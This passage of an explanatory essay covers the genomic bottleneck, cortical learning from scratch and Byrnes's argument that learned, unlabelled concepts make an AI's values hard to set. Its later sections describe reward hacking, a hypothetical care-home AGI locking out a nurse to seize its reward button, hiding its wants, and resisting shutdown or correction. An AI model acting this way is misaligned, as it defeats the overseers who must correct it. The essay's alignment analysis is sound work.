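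bits, or about 900,000 genomes. A cleverer list would be shorter. Most cortical connections are local, and naming targets only among the nearest million neurons would cut the 34 bits per connection to 20. But that saves less than half, and the list has to shrink almost a millionfold.

The genomes of small animals have room to list every connection in their nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Listing its connections takes roughly 58,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

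The calculation shows that the human genome can't contain an *arbitrary* wiring diagram. There are at most $2^{6 \times 10^9}$ different genomes of human length and vastly more possible diagrams, so genomes can specify only the tiny fraction of diagrams that a short description can generate. A grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours takes one sentence to describe, whether it has a hundred neurons or 16 billion. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) similarly argues that organisms pass on the mechanisms by which neurons make connections, not the network itself. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) takes the bottleneck as evidence that brain wiring must have a compact description. That follows only for the wiring that genes determine, since learning and chance can add information that isn't in the genome.

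A short description can also produce something complicated. Zador's example is the rule "find the network that plays Go as well as possible". The rule is short because it doesn't specify the network's weights, and whoever follows it still has to find them by playing games and adjusting the network. A genome with this kind of instruction would build a brain that learns from scratch.

Zador points out that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so evolution could presumably have given humans a bigger one. He suggests that our genome's limited size may be "a feature rather than a bug", because it forces evolution to keep general wiring rules and drop details that would not help the next generation. The lungfish is weak support for this. A genome 40 times larger than ours would still be some 20,000 times too small for the list of connections, so a mammal's genome would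 have to rely on compact rules at either size.

### What would fit

Although the genome is too small to hold a complete list, it may still hold some knowledge. The table gives a rough estimate, not taken from any published source, of how much information that would take. It uses the generous cortical counts above and the 180 distinguishable areas that Glasser and colleagues counted in 2016, a figure Byrnes cites.

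| Item | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for every area | 180 areas, 100 settings each, 16 bits per setting | 36 kilobytes |
| Connection strength between every pair of areas | 180 × 180 pairs, 8 bits each | 32 kilobytes |
| One feature detector | 10,000 weights, 8 bits each | 10 kilobytes |
| A different detector for each area | 180 detectors | 1.8 megabytes |
| Human genome | 3 billion nucleotides, 2 bits each | 750 megabytes |
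| Every connection strength in one average area | About 900 billion connections, 8 bits each | 900 gigabytes |

The genome has room for both the settings and a library of detectors. Even a tenth of the DNA could encode 7,500 detectors of this size. The bottleneck therefore doesn't settle whether areas differ only in their settings or also in innate content. It does rule out the version of evolutionary pretraining in which genes set each of an area's weights individually, as training does in an artificial network, because storing one area's weights would take more than a thousand genomes.

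This weakens the last step of Byrnes's argument from uniformity, that only learning could explain how one algorithm serves so many functions. Evolution could have given each area a little starting knowledge of its own with little DNA, but it could not have given each area most of the knowledge it holds in an adult.

The estimate leaves out how genes would set the strength of each connection. Genes only encode proteins, so the developing tissue needs some way to make the right connection strong and its neighbour weak. In the visual cortex, a neuron's position in the map of visual space could identify it. Neurons without such an orderly arrangement would need chemical labels, and nobody has shown that these exist for local cortical circuits.

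### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether a compact description can produce a network more useful than a grid. They used one artificial network, the p-network (for phenotype), to represent the brain and a much smaller one, the g-network, to represent the genome.

1. Give the p-network random weights and train it briefly on a task.
2. Give each of its neurons a label made of zeros and ones. For recognizing handwritten digits, the labels had 10 digits, and those of the neurons that receive the image encoded their position in it.
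3. Train the g-network to predict the strength of a connection from the labels of the two neurons it joins.
4. Throw away the p-network's weights and replace them with the g-network's predictions.
5. Train the p-network briefly again, and repeat the cycle. The image experiments used 500 rounds.

The labels loosely imitate molecules on the surface of neurons that help to decide which cells connect. Only the g-network counts as inherited. Because it has far fewer weights than the p-network, it can't memorize them and has to find regularities. In effect, the procedure looks for a g-network $G$ that minimizes

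$$J = E_0(G) + \lambda H(G),$$

where $E_0$ is the p-network's error *before* it trains on the task, $H$ is the information in the g-network, and $\lambda$ sets the price of information. In practice the researchers fixed the size of the g-network and minimized the error.

The deeper network needed an extra step because the g-networks at first generated such poor weights that the p-network couldn't train at all. The researchers mixed the generated weights with the trained ones and reduced the share of trained weights to nearly zero over the first part of the 500 rounds.

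| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 10% with random weights, 98% after full training |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | As above |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 10% with random weights, 89% after full training |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | As above |
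| BeamRider, a video game | About 3.3 million | 492-fold | Close to the trained score | Random weights score about half as much |
| Running in a simulated body | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | Random weights leave it flailing in place |

In BeamRider, the untrained network still played very well at about 3,500-fold compression. These networks contain innate content by the re-randomization test. Shuvaev and colleagues ran a version of that test by shuffling the weights generated for the digit task, and accuracy fell to chance. But the shuffled network then learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, so some of the benefit came from the overall mix of weak and strong connections, regardless of their positions.

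On the photographs, the compressed networks of Shuvaev and colleagues started out far ahead of random ones and then improved at the usual rate. Midler and Pan Vazquez got almost the opposite result by simulating evolution. Their evolved networks performed no better than random ones at first but learned about ten times faster. Early competence and fast learning are evidently separate, so evolution could in principle have given the cortex either one without the other.

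Shuvaev and colleagues also expected the bottleneck to preserve general features that would help with new tasks. In their first test, however, a network that started with weights generated for handwritten digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. They suspect that both tasks were too simple to require general knowledge about images.

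Transfer worked better between a harder pair of tasks. The researchers retrained the network trained on photographs to recognize pictures of house numbers. Copying all its trained weights cut the training time from about 20 passes through the data to one. Weights generated by the g-networks did equally well, although they came from 92 times fewer numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes with generated weights and 4.8 with copied ones. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. If brains are similar, evolution would gain most by storing general features for the early stages of sensory processing in the genome, and might do harm by storing anything specific for the later stages.

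In the running task, which rewarded forward speed, ordinary networks often learned to tumble along on their heads or slide on their backs. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The compressed networks ran normally. When the researchers raised the simulated gravity by 50%, all the networks did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much sooner because they had no odd ways of moving to unlearn. This was one small simulation, with four training runs per condition in the main comparison.

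The experiments show that a compact rule can specify a network that works before it learns, but not that the cortex is such a network. The researchers say that the model isn't a realistic account of development or evolution. What the p-network learns in one generation changes the "genome" of the next, which Darwinian evolution doesn't allow. The same g-network also always produces the same p-network, whereas real development is noisy. The compression is modest compared with the factor of 900,000 by which the cortex's list of connections would have to shrink.

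That last gap may matter less than it seems, because a rule can stay small as the network grows. Each neuron needs only enough labels to distinguish it from the others, and 34 yes-or-no labels are enough for 16 billion neurons. No one knows whether a rule that small could produce anything useful at that scale.

### Inherited learning rules and repeated modules

A genome could also spend its limited space on instructions for learning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, simulated the evolution of rules of the form

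$$w \leftarrow w + m\,(A\,xy + B\,x + C\,y + D),$$

where $w$ is a connection's weight, $x$ and $y$ are the activity of the neurons on its two sides, and $m$ is a signal, loosely based on dopamine, that turns learning up or down. Evolution chooses $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. If every connection had its own four numbers, a layer that joins 100 neurons to 100 others would need 40,000 of them, four times as many as the weights they control. Wang and colleagues attached the numbers to neurons instead, so that each connection's rule combines the values of the two neurons it joins. The same layer then needs 800.

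Wang and colleagues tested the rules in random mazes, where simulated animals that could perceive only their immediate surroundings had to find a goal in an unknown location. The animals' networks began with random weights every time. In the hardest mazes, these networks, with about 1,300 evolved numbers, outperformed a standard recurrent network with more than 20,000. So a genomic bottleneck is compatible with inheriting either knowledge, as in the networks of Shuvaev and colleagues, or a way to acquire it, as in these networks.

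Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, studied a case in between. Their network was a chain of modules with identical internal connections, each with 20 to 80 neurons. It received a string of ones and zeros and had to output, for instance, whether the number of ones among the last few digits was odd or even. For a harder version that depended on more digits, the network added another copy of the module. A g-network generated the connections between one module and the next from the positions of the two neurons being connected and the module's place in the chain. The network still had to learn how to read an answer from each module.

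With 80 neurons in a module, each new copy adds 6,400 connections. When the network learned these connections directly, the number of trained weights grew with every module, whereas the g-network stayed almost the same size. Networks with small modules were also less affected by random noise in their connections when a g-network had generated the weights. Some of that advantage may come from differences in weight size, because Hamidi and colleagues added the same absolute amount of noise in both cases.

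The generated wiring was also simpler. Its connections were similar from one module to the next (correlations of 0.67 to 0.90), while those in the directly trained networks were almost unrelated (0.05 to 0.14). Two to six basic patterns were enough to reconstruct 90% of the generated wiring across the first 30 modules, compared with more than 25 for the directly trained wiring. The bottleneck thus favoured something like a uniform cortex, in which one pattern repeats with small variations.

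This adds a third option besides random weights and working circuits. The genome might specify orderly connections among repeated units, while the connections that turn their activity into useful output still have to be learned. Such a cortex would be useless at birth and so would meet Byrnes's main definition of learning from scratch, although its starting weights would be far from random. But Hamidi and colleagues trained their g-networks by ordinary error correction, not simulated evolution, and some took much longer than others to start improving, depending on their random starting weights.

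### From the bottleneck to animal behaviour

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour "is encoded in the genome" rather than produced by clever learning algorithms. He argues mainly from what young animals can do, and less from the size of the genome. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mouse dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Rats that have never met a fox avoid the smell of fox urine.

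Zador also gives an evolutionary argument. Suppose that one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the two are otherwise equal, more of the first species survive infancy, and they reproduce sooner. Shuvaev and colleagues simulated a version of this competition in which an animal's chance of surviving each moment depended on its performance. Within several dozen generations, the animals with innate skill had replaced those that had to learn everything. They note that their simulation doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long. Zador argues that learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance, for example in an environment that changes within a lifetime. An animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees but have to learn where the fruit is.

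The bottleneck explains how evolution could store such behaviour, but it isn't evidence that evolution did. Some people draw the opposite lesson from it. Wang and colleagues argue that animals acquire more information during their lives than they inherit. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (Khan and Venkatesan, 2024), a theoretical essay without data of its own, proposes that tighter genetic limits lead to brains that depend more on learning.

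Byrnes objects that Zador lumps the cortex and brainstem together, and he is right about most of the examples in Zador's paper, because they describe what a whole animal does. But the brainstem may not be responsible for the behavior in each case, and deer mouse burrowing would be worth checking.

Two of Zador's examples do concern the cortex, at least as Byrnes defines it. Rat pups form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore an open area outside the nest, and people have a cortical region specialized for faces. Zador says that in both cases the content is learned and only the "scaffolding" is innate. For the hippocampus, this is close to Byrnes's view, since an innate tendency to form maps quickly could be part of the learning rule and the architecture. Faces are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view, because Zador thinks the scaffolding includes circuitry for processing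 them. The macaques that grew up without seeing faces had no face regions, which is evidence against innate face circuitry, but there were only three of them.

Zador's view of the cortex in general is rather like Byrnes's. He notes that the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, and suggests that the genomic bottleneck favours a generic circuit that can support many tasks. His disagreement with Byrnes is therefore narrower than his paper's abstract implies, and is about whether some of that generic circuitry contains knowledge at the start.

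### What cell-type counts measure

According to an essay in Asterisk, the disproportionate number of cell types in the mouse hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem suggests that evolution put its detailed instructions there, because a learner needs only "a generic, somewhat random scaffold" while a teacher needs many specialized parts. The cell type count comes from Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*.

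Surveys of this kind sort cells into clusters by gene expression. *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas*, a preprint on the whole mouse brain, found 5,200 clusters, more than 5,000 of them neuronal, grouped into 306 broader subclasses. Most neuronal subclasses were each concentrated in only one of 11 major regions. The published version, *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, measured concentration by comparing a subclass's density in a region with its average density across the brain.

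A brain region with more cell types can have more precise circuits without any learning. Genes can't easily wire two neurons differently if the same genes are active in both, so a rule such as "connect to type 12" applies to every neuron of that type within range. If a region has a million neurons of 10 equally common types, the rule picks out 100,000 neurons. With 1,000 types, it picks out 1,000. The rules would also fit easily in the genome, since a table with one byte for every pair of 5,000 types takes 25 megabytes, about 3% of a genome the size of ours. *A Comprehensive Atlas of Cell Type Density Patterns* (2025) likewise treats a region's mix of cell types as the foundation for its specialized circuits.

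But a count of types measures innate knowledge at best indirectly. The number depends on how finely the researchers divide the clusters, and neurons might differ for reasons unrelated to stored behaviour. The hypothalamus, for example, may need a different chemical messenger for each bodily function it regulates. Conversely, a few types can support precise wiring if neurons also use their position, as the axons from the thalamus do when they form a rough map in V1. The mouse cortex has only several dozen fine types of excitatory neuron, so genes that worked by type alone could do little more there than set average connection rates. Labels that vary among neurons of one type, like those in the g-network experiments, could specify much more, and a survey might not recognize them as types.

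The regions in these surveys don't quite match Byrnes's division either. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* groups the striatum and pallidum together as the cerebral nuclei, whereas Byrnes includes the striatum but not the pallidum in the Learning Subsystem. The preprint found neuronal subclasses that spanned the two. A proper test of his hypothesis would count cell types on each side of his boundary and correct for the number of neurons. A large difference would favour his view that the steering parts contain more innate circuitry, but it couldn't prove that the cortex contains none.

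### Random wiring that forces later stages to learn

Byrnes's more direct argument rests on the random mixing of incoming signals that he attributes to the granule cells of layer 4. Neuroscientists call such mixing *pattern separation* because it makes similar inputs produce less similar activity. The hippocampus also has granule cells, and the human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of the brain's neurons. The Kenyon cells in the fruit fly's mushroom body also seem to perform pattern separation.

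Suppose that a neuron should respond when exactly one of two signals, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is on. No weighted sum of the two can do this, because any weights that make it respond to each signal alone also make it respond to both. Now add a granule cell that computes $g = 0.75x_1 + 0.75x_2 - 1$ and stays silent when the result is negative. It gives 0.5 when both signals are on and 0 otherwise. The neuron can then compute

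$$y = x_1 + x_2 - 4g,$$

which is 1 when one signal is on and 0 when both or neither are. In a second brain, chance might have connected the granule cell only to the first signal, so that $g = 1.5x_1 - 1$. With the same weights as before, the neuron would give −1 when only the first signal is on, which is wrong. Somewhere among thousands of granule cells there is probably one with the useful combination, but its location differs from brain to brain. Genes can't set the right weights in advance, and the neuron has to learn which granule cells to use.

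Artificial networks usually work better if the first layer learns too. Byrnes thinks evolution may have left the first layer fixed and random because neurons can easily learn by adjusting one layer of connections, but sending error signals back through several layers is difficult or perhaps impossible.

Besides the differences between genetically identical flies, he has two reasons to think that the wiring is random on a small scale. First, random combinations would work, with statistical guarantees that different inputs rarely activate the same cells. Second, he finds it hard to imagine how a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify exactly what each of 50 billion granule cells connects to, since even one bit per cell would fill eight genomes.

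The last reason, like every argument from the bottleneck, rules out a genome that specifies an arbitrary choice for each cell, but not one that specifies a rule for all of them. The fly evidence is much better, but flies have no cortex. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* makes similar randomness plausible in other animals, since development is noisy enough to produce variation that nobody could predict from a genome.

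In the comments under Byrnes's post, Jan accepted the argument for the cerebellum and the fly but not for the cortex. He pointed out that the sensory and motor areas contain orderly maps, so neighbouring cells in layer 4 receive similar signals. It may therefore not matter much which of them a neuron in layers 2 and 3 connects to. If 20 neighbouring cells respond to roughly vertical edges at roughly the same place, a neuron that receives signals from any five of them will too. Evolution could use this to give the upper layers some structure in advance.

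This objection is serious because random connections among neighbouring cells erase any innate knowledge that depends on which individual cell does what, but not knowledge that depends only on which group of cells is active. However, Jan's point holds only if the map exists first, and the sharper features of these maps seem to depend on spontaneous activity. If the cortex learns the map from retinal waves, the upper layers could inherit only a coarse preference for signals from a certain place.

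Jan's second objection was that connections from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 are not random. They go to particular parts of the receiving neuron's dendrites, the branches that collect its inputs, and neighbouring synapses tend to be active together. He recognized that learning could have produced this order from a random start, but thought the tuned neurons in animals without visual experience counted against that. Those neurons don't settle the question either if retinal waves could have trained them. A better test would compare the connections between layer 4 and layers 2 and 3 in genetically identical mice, before any activity has reached the cortex. If the same cell types in the same places connected differently in each mouse, that would support Byrnes, as the flies do.

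Even then, the result would cover only part of the cortex. Jan noted that the argument doesn't apply to areas such as the motor cortex, and Byrnes himself claims only that many areas have granule cells. For areas without them, he has to rely on the similarity between areas and on the behaviour of newborns.

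## Why a learned world-model makes an AI's values hard to set

If chance determines which cells in the cortex end up carrying useful information, genes can't attach a desire to any particular cell in advance. A programmer who built a machine the same way would have the same problem. Nobody has shown that the cortex starts out empty, but if Byrnes is right that it does, and engineers copy that design, they would have to choose the machine's goals before it had any concepts in which to state them.

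### The argument in four premises

Byrnes outlines the argument in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* and develops it in *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of his series. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The machine's *world-model*, its store of knowledge about how things are and what leads to what, grows during training and contains nothing useful at first.
2. The entries in the world-model carry no labels. No programmer put them there, so no programmer has a list of which entry stands for what.
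3. The goals that people would want the machine to have, such as "act ethically" or "solve Alzheimer's", refer to abstract concepts. Inside the machine, those concepts exist only as entries in the world-model, if they exist at all.
4. Programmers write the reward function in advance, and it can use only quantities that its code can compute.

If all four hold, programmers can't write "care about people" directly into the code, because nothing the code can compute corresponds to people or caring.

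The first premise is the learning-from-scratch hypothesis applied to a machine. To illustrate the second, Byrnes writes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the cortex ends up with a vast number of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The third is hard to dispute, because nobody has a definition of kindness that avoids other concepts of the same sort. By contrast, a few lines of code can check whether a chess player has won, because the rules define a win in terms of the board.

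Designers have looked for a way around the fourth premise. Byrnes imagines a team that has written a 700-page philosophy book on what it means for an AGI to act ethically, and he thinks nobody knows how to turn such a book into code that outputs a reward. He says that researchers instead tend to pick goals whose reward they can compute. In AI safety via debate, for example, two copies of an AGI argue for opposite answers to a question and the winner gets +1. Debate is an odd way to get an answer, but its reward can be computed because a judge can name a winner. Nobody knows how to compute a reward for giving the right answer to a question they can't answer themselves.

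The premise is too strong if it means that a reward function must be a short rule. Programmers could have the reward function call another trained network, such as a language model that reads a record of the machine's actions and scores them for kindness. The code would then compute something related to kindness, but the machine would learn from whatever that network scores highly, which could differ from kindness in cases nobody had thought of. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimizes the measure.

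Byrnes thinks the same obstacle applied to evolution. Natural selection would have favored a desire for many descendants, but the genome can't specify which neurons will represent descendants in a given brain, and some people never form the concept. Marblestone adds in his Asterisk essay that a reward for reproduction itself would come far too late to teach a young animal anything.

### A machine that should care about the residents

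Suppose a company builds a brain-like AGI to help run a care home, and wants it to care about the residents.

The programmers might try to make the reward depend directly on the machine's concept of distress. After a year of training, perhaps unit 17 is active whenever the machine believes that a resident is in distress, so a line of code could subtract that unit's activity from the reward. But they have to write the line before training, when they can't know which unit to use. In a second copy with different starting weights, distress might be represented by a pattern across units 4, 90 and 212, while unit 17 responds to wet floors.

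They might then choose something the code can compute, such as the number of smiling faces in view of the cameras. The machine could raise its reward by holding photographs of smiling people up to the lens. Cases like this are common in AI research. Byrnes mentions a program that learned to survive indefinitely in Tetris by pausing the game. He argues that there is no principled line between a loophole and a clever solution the designer hadn't thought of, so a system that can find such solutions will also find loopholes.

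The third option is a button. A nurse watches the machine and presses the button whenever the residents are doing well, and each press gives a reward of 1. From these rewards the machine learns a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. Let $h$ be 1 if the plan leaves the residents well and 0 otherwise, let $b$ be 1 if it ends with a press of the button, and let the estimate be

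$$V = w_h h + w_b b.$$

During training the nurse is always there and always judges correctly, so $h$ and $b$ are always equal. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 therefore predicts every reward perfectly. Different pairs give different predictions only for plans that the machine has not yet tried.

| $w_h$ | $w_b$ | Lock the nurse out and press the button | Comfort a resident when no one is there to press it |
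|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The company can't tell from the training data which row it has. Byrnes gives the example of a machine that gets a negative reward when people catch it lying. It might learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. If the care-home machine ever seizes the button, it receives a reward of 1 in a case where $h$ is 0. The only weights that fit all its experience are then 0 for the residents and 1 for the button.

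Byrnes divides the problem into *outer alignment*, where the reward function agrees with what the designers intended, and *inner alignment*, where the value function agrees with the reward function. By these definitions, the machine in the top row is inner-misaligned because it underestimates the reward for seizing the button, yet it is the machine the company wanted. Byrnes recognizes that an update can make the value function more accurate and still be bad, and he doubts that the two problems can be solved separately.

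The smile counter and the button both reward things an outside observer could see. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist" and believes that in a brain-like AGI they always lead to serious misalignment, a claim he defends elsewhere. He puts his hope in reward functions that also depend on what the machine is thinking, but these bring back the problem of finding unit 17.

Byrnes thinks an intelligent machine would work out what the company meant, but he distinguishes understanding a goal from adopting it. He borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and meant us to eat our children. We would understand what they intended and still refuse to do it.

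A near miss matters because a machine that mainly wants the button pressed has reason to stop anyone from switching it off, reprogramming it or taking the button away. A machine with almost any other long-term goal would have similar reasons to resist interference, which Byrnes and others call *instrumental convergence*. Today researchers fix a bad reward function by training a system, seeing what it does, and changing the code. Byrnes expects this to work well until a machine can plan around the correction, for instance by hiding what it wants. He doesn't think every motivation would lead a machine to resist correction. People have a mixture of preferences, some of them not about future outcomes, and he thinks a brain-like AGI could too.

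### How the brain may attach reactions to learned concepts

People care about each other, so if the cortex learns from scratch, the brain must have some way around the obstacle. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The shame comes largely from the Steering Subsystem, which has no representation of "scientist" or "admire". Those concepts are patterns in the cortex, and their location differs from brain to brain. He relates this to cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's *symbol grounding problem*, which asks how abstract symbols connect to things in the world.

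Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls *Thought Assessors*. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for goosebumps, crying or fleeing. According to Asterisk, Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and nearby structures. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought will be overall, which makes it the brain's version of the value function.

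Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. On his account, circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger, such as pawing or tickling, but has no other reason to think it is in serious trouble. Take a baby whose father tickles it in the living room. One cortical unit, $c_1$, has come to represent his approaching hands and another, $c_2$, the living room. Let $s$ be 1 when the hypothalamus triggers laughter and 0 when it doesn't. The laughter Thought Assessor predicts

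$$p = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2$$

and corrects its weights after each event:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(s - p)\,c_i.$$

Suppose both weights start at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The first tickle raises both weights to 0.5. The baby then spends a quiet minute in the living room, where the assessor wrongly predicts 0.5, and $w_2$ falls to 0.25. If tickles and quiet minutes keep alternating, $w_1$ approaches 1 and $w_2$ approaches 0, so the hands come to trigger the innate reaction. The genome had to supply the learning rule, the tickle-detecting circuit and a fixed connection from the assessor to the hypothalamus, but it did not have to identify $c_1$. In another baby the hands might be $c_{5000}$, and the same rule would raise that weight instead.

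The hypothalamus can then react to the prediction as well as to the tickle. As the child's concepts grow more abstract, the same assessor can respond to peekaboo, then to jokes and awkward moments, whenever the child recognizes a little danger in a generally safe situation. Marblestone suggests that each laugh in turn teaches the cortex to classify the situation as playful or friendly.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of his series, Byrnes applies the same idea to imprinting. Goslings follow whatever suitable object they saw between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, normally their mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes proposes that when a crude detector in the brainstem picks up something roughly mother-like during those hours, it sends a training signal to a "mommy" assessor, which learns what that object looks like. The signal then stops permanently,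 and the assessor keeps its weights. A reward for being near whatever activates the assessor would make the gosling follow that object.

Caring about others requires reacting to what they feel. Byrnes suggests that the assessors produce such reactions almost by accident. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" shares some neurons with "my stomach is getting punched", so the assessor that predicts a cringe responds weakly to it. The Steering Subsystem receives this as a brief signal about another person's state, and an innate circuit can respond to it. The response depends on the circuit. Byrnes thinks compassion, envy and schadenfreude all use such signals, so the mechanism alone isn't enough to make someone kind.

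### How much of this anyone has tested

The evidence is better for the innate half of the theory than for its link to learned concepts. Besides the large number of cell types in the steering regions, Asterisk cites work from Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company, and from David Anderson's lab at Caltech on a hypothalamic circuit that controls mating. Researchers have also found circuits for laughter in tickled rats. These experiments are good evidence that the Steering Subsystem contains specific social reactions, but they don't show that learned predictors attach those reactions to concepts in the cortex.

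Songbirds provide closer evidence that reward can depend on something learned, as the theory requires. A young bird memorizes an older tutor's song and practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came out nearer to the tutor's song or further from it. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. These findings don't show that one of Byrnes's Thought Assessors makes the comparison, and a bird's song is much simpler than a concept like "colleague".

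Marblestone thinks that testing the theory properly would take large brain-mapping projects and several years. Byrnes calls his account of imprinting plausible but says he hasn't read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct. He favors it partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts if the cortex learns from scratch. He acknowledges the alternative that no such mechanism exists and the cortex doesn't learn from scratch. That alternative would become much more likely if Thought Assessors don't exist, so testing for them would also indirectly test the claim about the cortex.

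### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two broad routes for designers. On the *controlled AGI* route, they try to give the machine a specific goal, such as "design a better solar cell without causing catastrophic side-effects". On the *social-instinct AGI* route, they find out which innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem lead people to behave morally, install an edited version of those drives, and let the machine's goals develop from there instead of choosing them.

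Designers who take the controlled route need neuroscience to supply a general theory of motivation that explains how Thought Assessors learn and how reward becomes attached to one concept and not another. They don't need an inventory of human instincts, because they would replace the assessors for goosebumps and crying with their own, perhaps one for "I am being helpful". In *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes says he studies motivation because designers will want a brain-like AGI to have some motivations and lack others, such as a wish to escape human control.

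To train such assessors, people could label videos. Byrnes suggests, as one option, rewarding the AGI whenever it attends to a happy character, so that it comes to want people to be happy, though he says this sounds stupid. But a video of Alice deceiving Bob might teach the AGI to dislike deception among others without making it reluctant to deceive. A concept can also change after the AGI has been trained on the labels. For example, an AGI that wants to do "what the human wants" may begin with a simple idea of what a person is, and later learn that people have contradictory wishes. Nobody knows what the goal would then refer to. Byrnes also points out that nature contains no example of a controlled AGI, so this approach might turn out to be impossible.

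The social-instinct route has an example in nature, since human instincts sometimes produce kind people. But it requires more neuroscience, because researchers would have to work out what the relevant circuits compute. Byrnes thinks these circuits are at least partly separate. If so, designers could weaken the one behind schadenfreude and strengthen the one behind compassion, though he expects side effects. He thinks a complete account is unlikely, but that researchers might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour.

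This incompleteness weakens the safety argument. Designers can't predict the machine's behavior just by observing people, because it will have a different childhood, imperfect copies of the drives, and possibly ten times as many neurons as a human brain. They would need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, and nobody has written one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes takes up a small part of this problem, the question of which virtues an AGI would come to take pride in. He describes two ways people come to take pride in something. They may look up to others who value it, or they may love the thing itself, so that it gradually becomes part of how they see themselves.

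Byrnes rejects the idea that a loving upbringing could replace the instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees as family members, and the stories often end in serious injury. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a child responds to kind parents because evolution built that response, and that programmers would have to build it into an AI too. An upbringing would also be slow. If hardware could run a brain-like algorithm a thousand times faster than a brain, 20 years of experience would take a week, but not if the training required thousands of hours of conversation with a person. A machine that keeps learning will also eventually learn from the real world, where no designer controls what it encounters. Byrnes still thinks childhood matters, because people from different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life, and an AGI may make irreversible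 decisions early.

He recommends work on both routes, since they can be combined and nobody knows whether either is feasible. Neither would protect against competition. In a world with many AGIs, he expects competition to create pressure to loosen the controls on AGIs built by one route and to make those built by the other more selfish.

### Whether researchers could read the concepts

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network represent. If they succeeded, they could find the entry for "the resident is in distress" after training and connect the reward to it, so the missing labels would be only a temporary problem.

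Byrnes gives four replies. Some entries may be hard to describe, like the thousands of habits that make a good salesperson persuasive. If each entry takes careful study, nobody will get through millions of them. Because a brain-like AGI keeps learning, its concepts and desires would shift and the work would have to start again. And a company that kept pausing its machine for inspection might lose to a less careful competitor running 100,000 machines at full speed.

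The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a designer who just wants to attach a reward needs to find only a few concepts. The designer would still need to read the rest to check that nothing else in the machine works against the goal, but other AI systems could do much of that reading. The third reply is the strongest, because a correct label can become wrong later. The fourth is about what companies would choose to do, and wouldn't apply if governments required inspections. Byrnes supports interpretability as one part of a plan. Thought Assessors are a crude form of it, since each one translates a pattern in the cortex into a signal that a fixed circuit can use.

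### The evidence from language models

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has argued from experience with language models that training easily shapes an AI's values. Developers can influence a model's behaviour in millions of situations, which is far more control than parents, schools or governments have over anyone's learning. They can also intervene directly in its processing, which people seldom do to one another, and then only by crude methods such as getting someone drunk. The concepts inside a language model are also learned and unlabelled, yet chatbots mostly do what users mean, which suggests that the argument from learned concepts is weaker than it seems.

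Byrnes replies that chatbots get this from imitation. A model that has learned to predict what people write also learns to act roughly as people would, with ordinary common sense, without anyone having to specify a goal. An algorithm like the brain's has no such step and must get its goals through rewards, so its designers face the care home problem again. Byrnes also thinks imitation has a drawback, because it keeps models from working out things far beyond existing knowledge in the way human societies have.

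Byrnes's reply answers the claim about values better than the claim about control. Designers could inspect, copy, reset and retrain a brain-like AGI whether or not it learned by imitation, a freedom evolution never had with human brains. A machine able to plan around its designers could take that freedom away, and Byrnes and his critics disagree about whether the designers would notice in time. The claim that imitation limits what models can discover is also disputed, and is harder to assess now that developers train models by reinforcement learning as well. If Byrnes is right, models should become less reliable at following the spirit of an instruction as more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, other things being equal.

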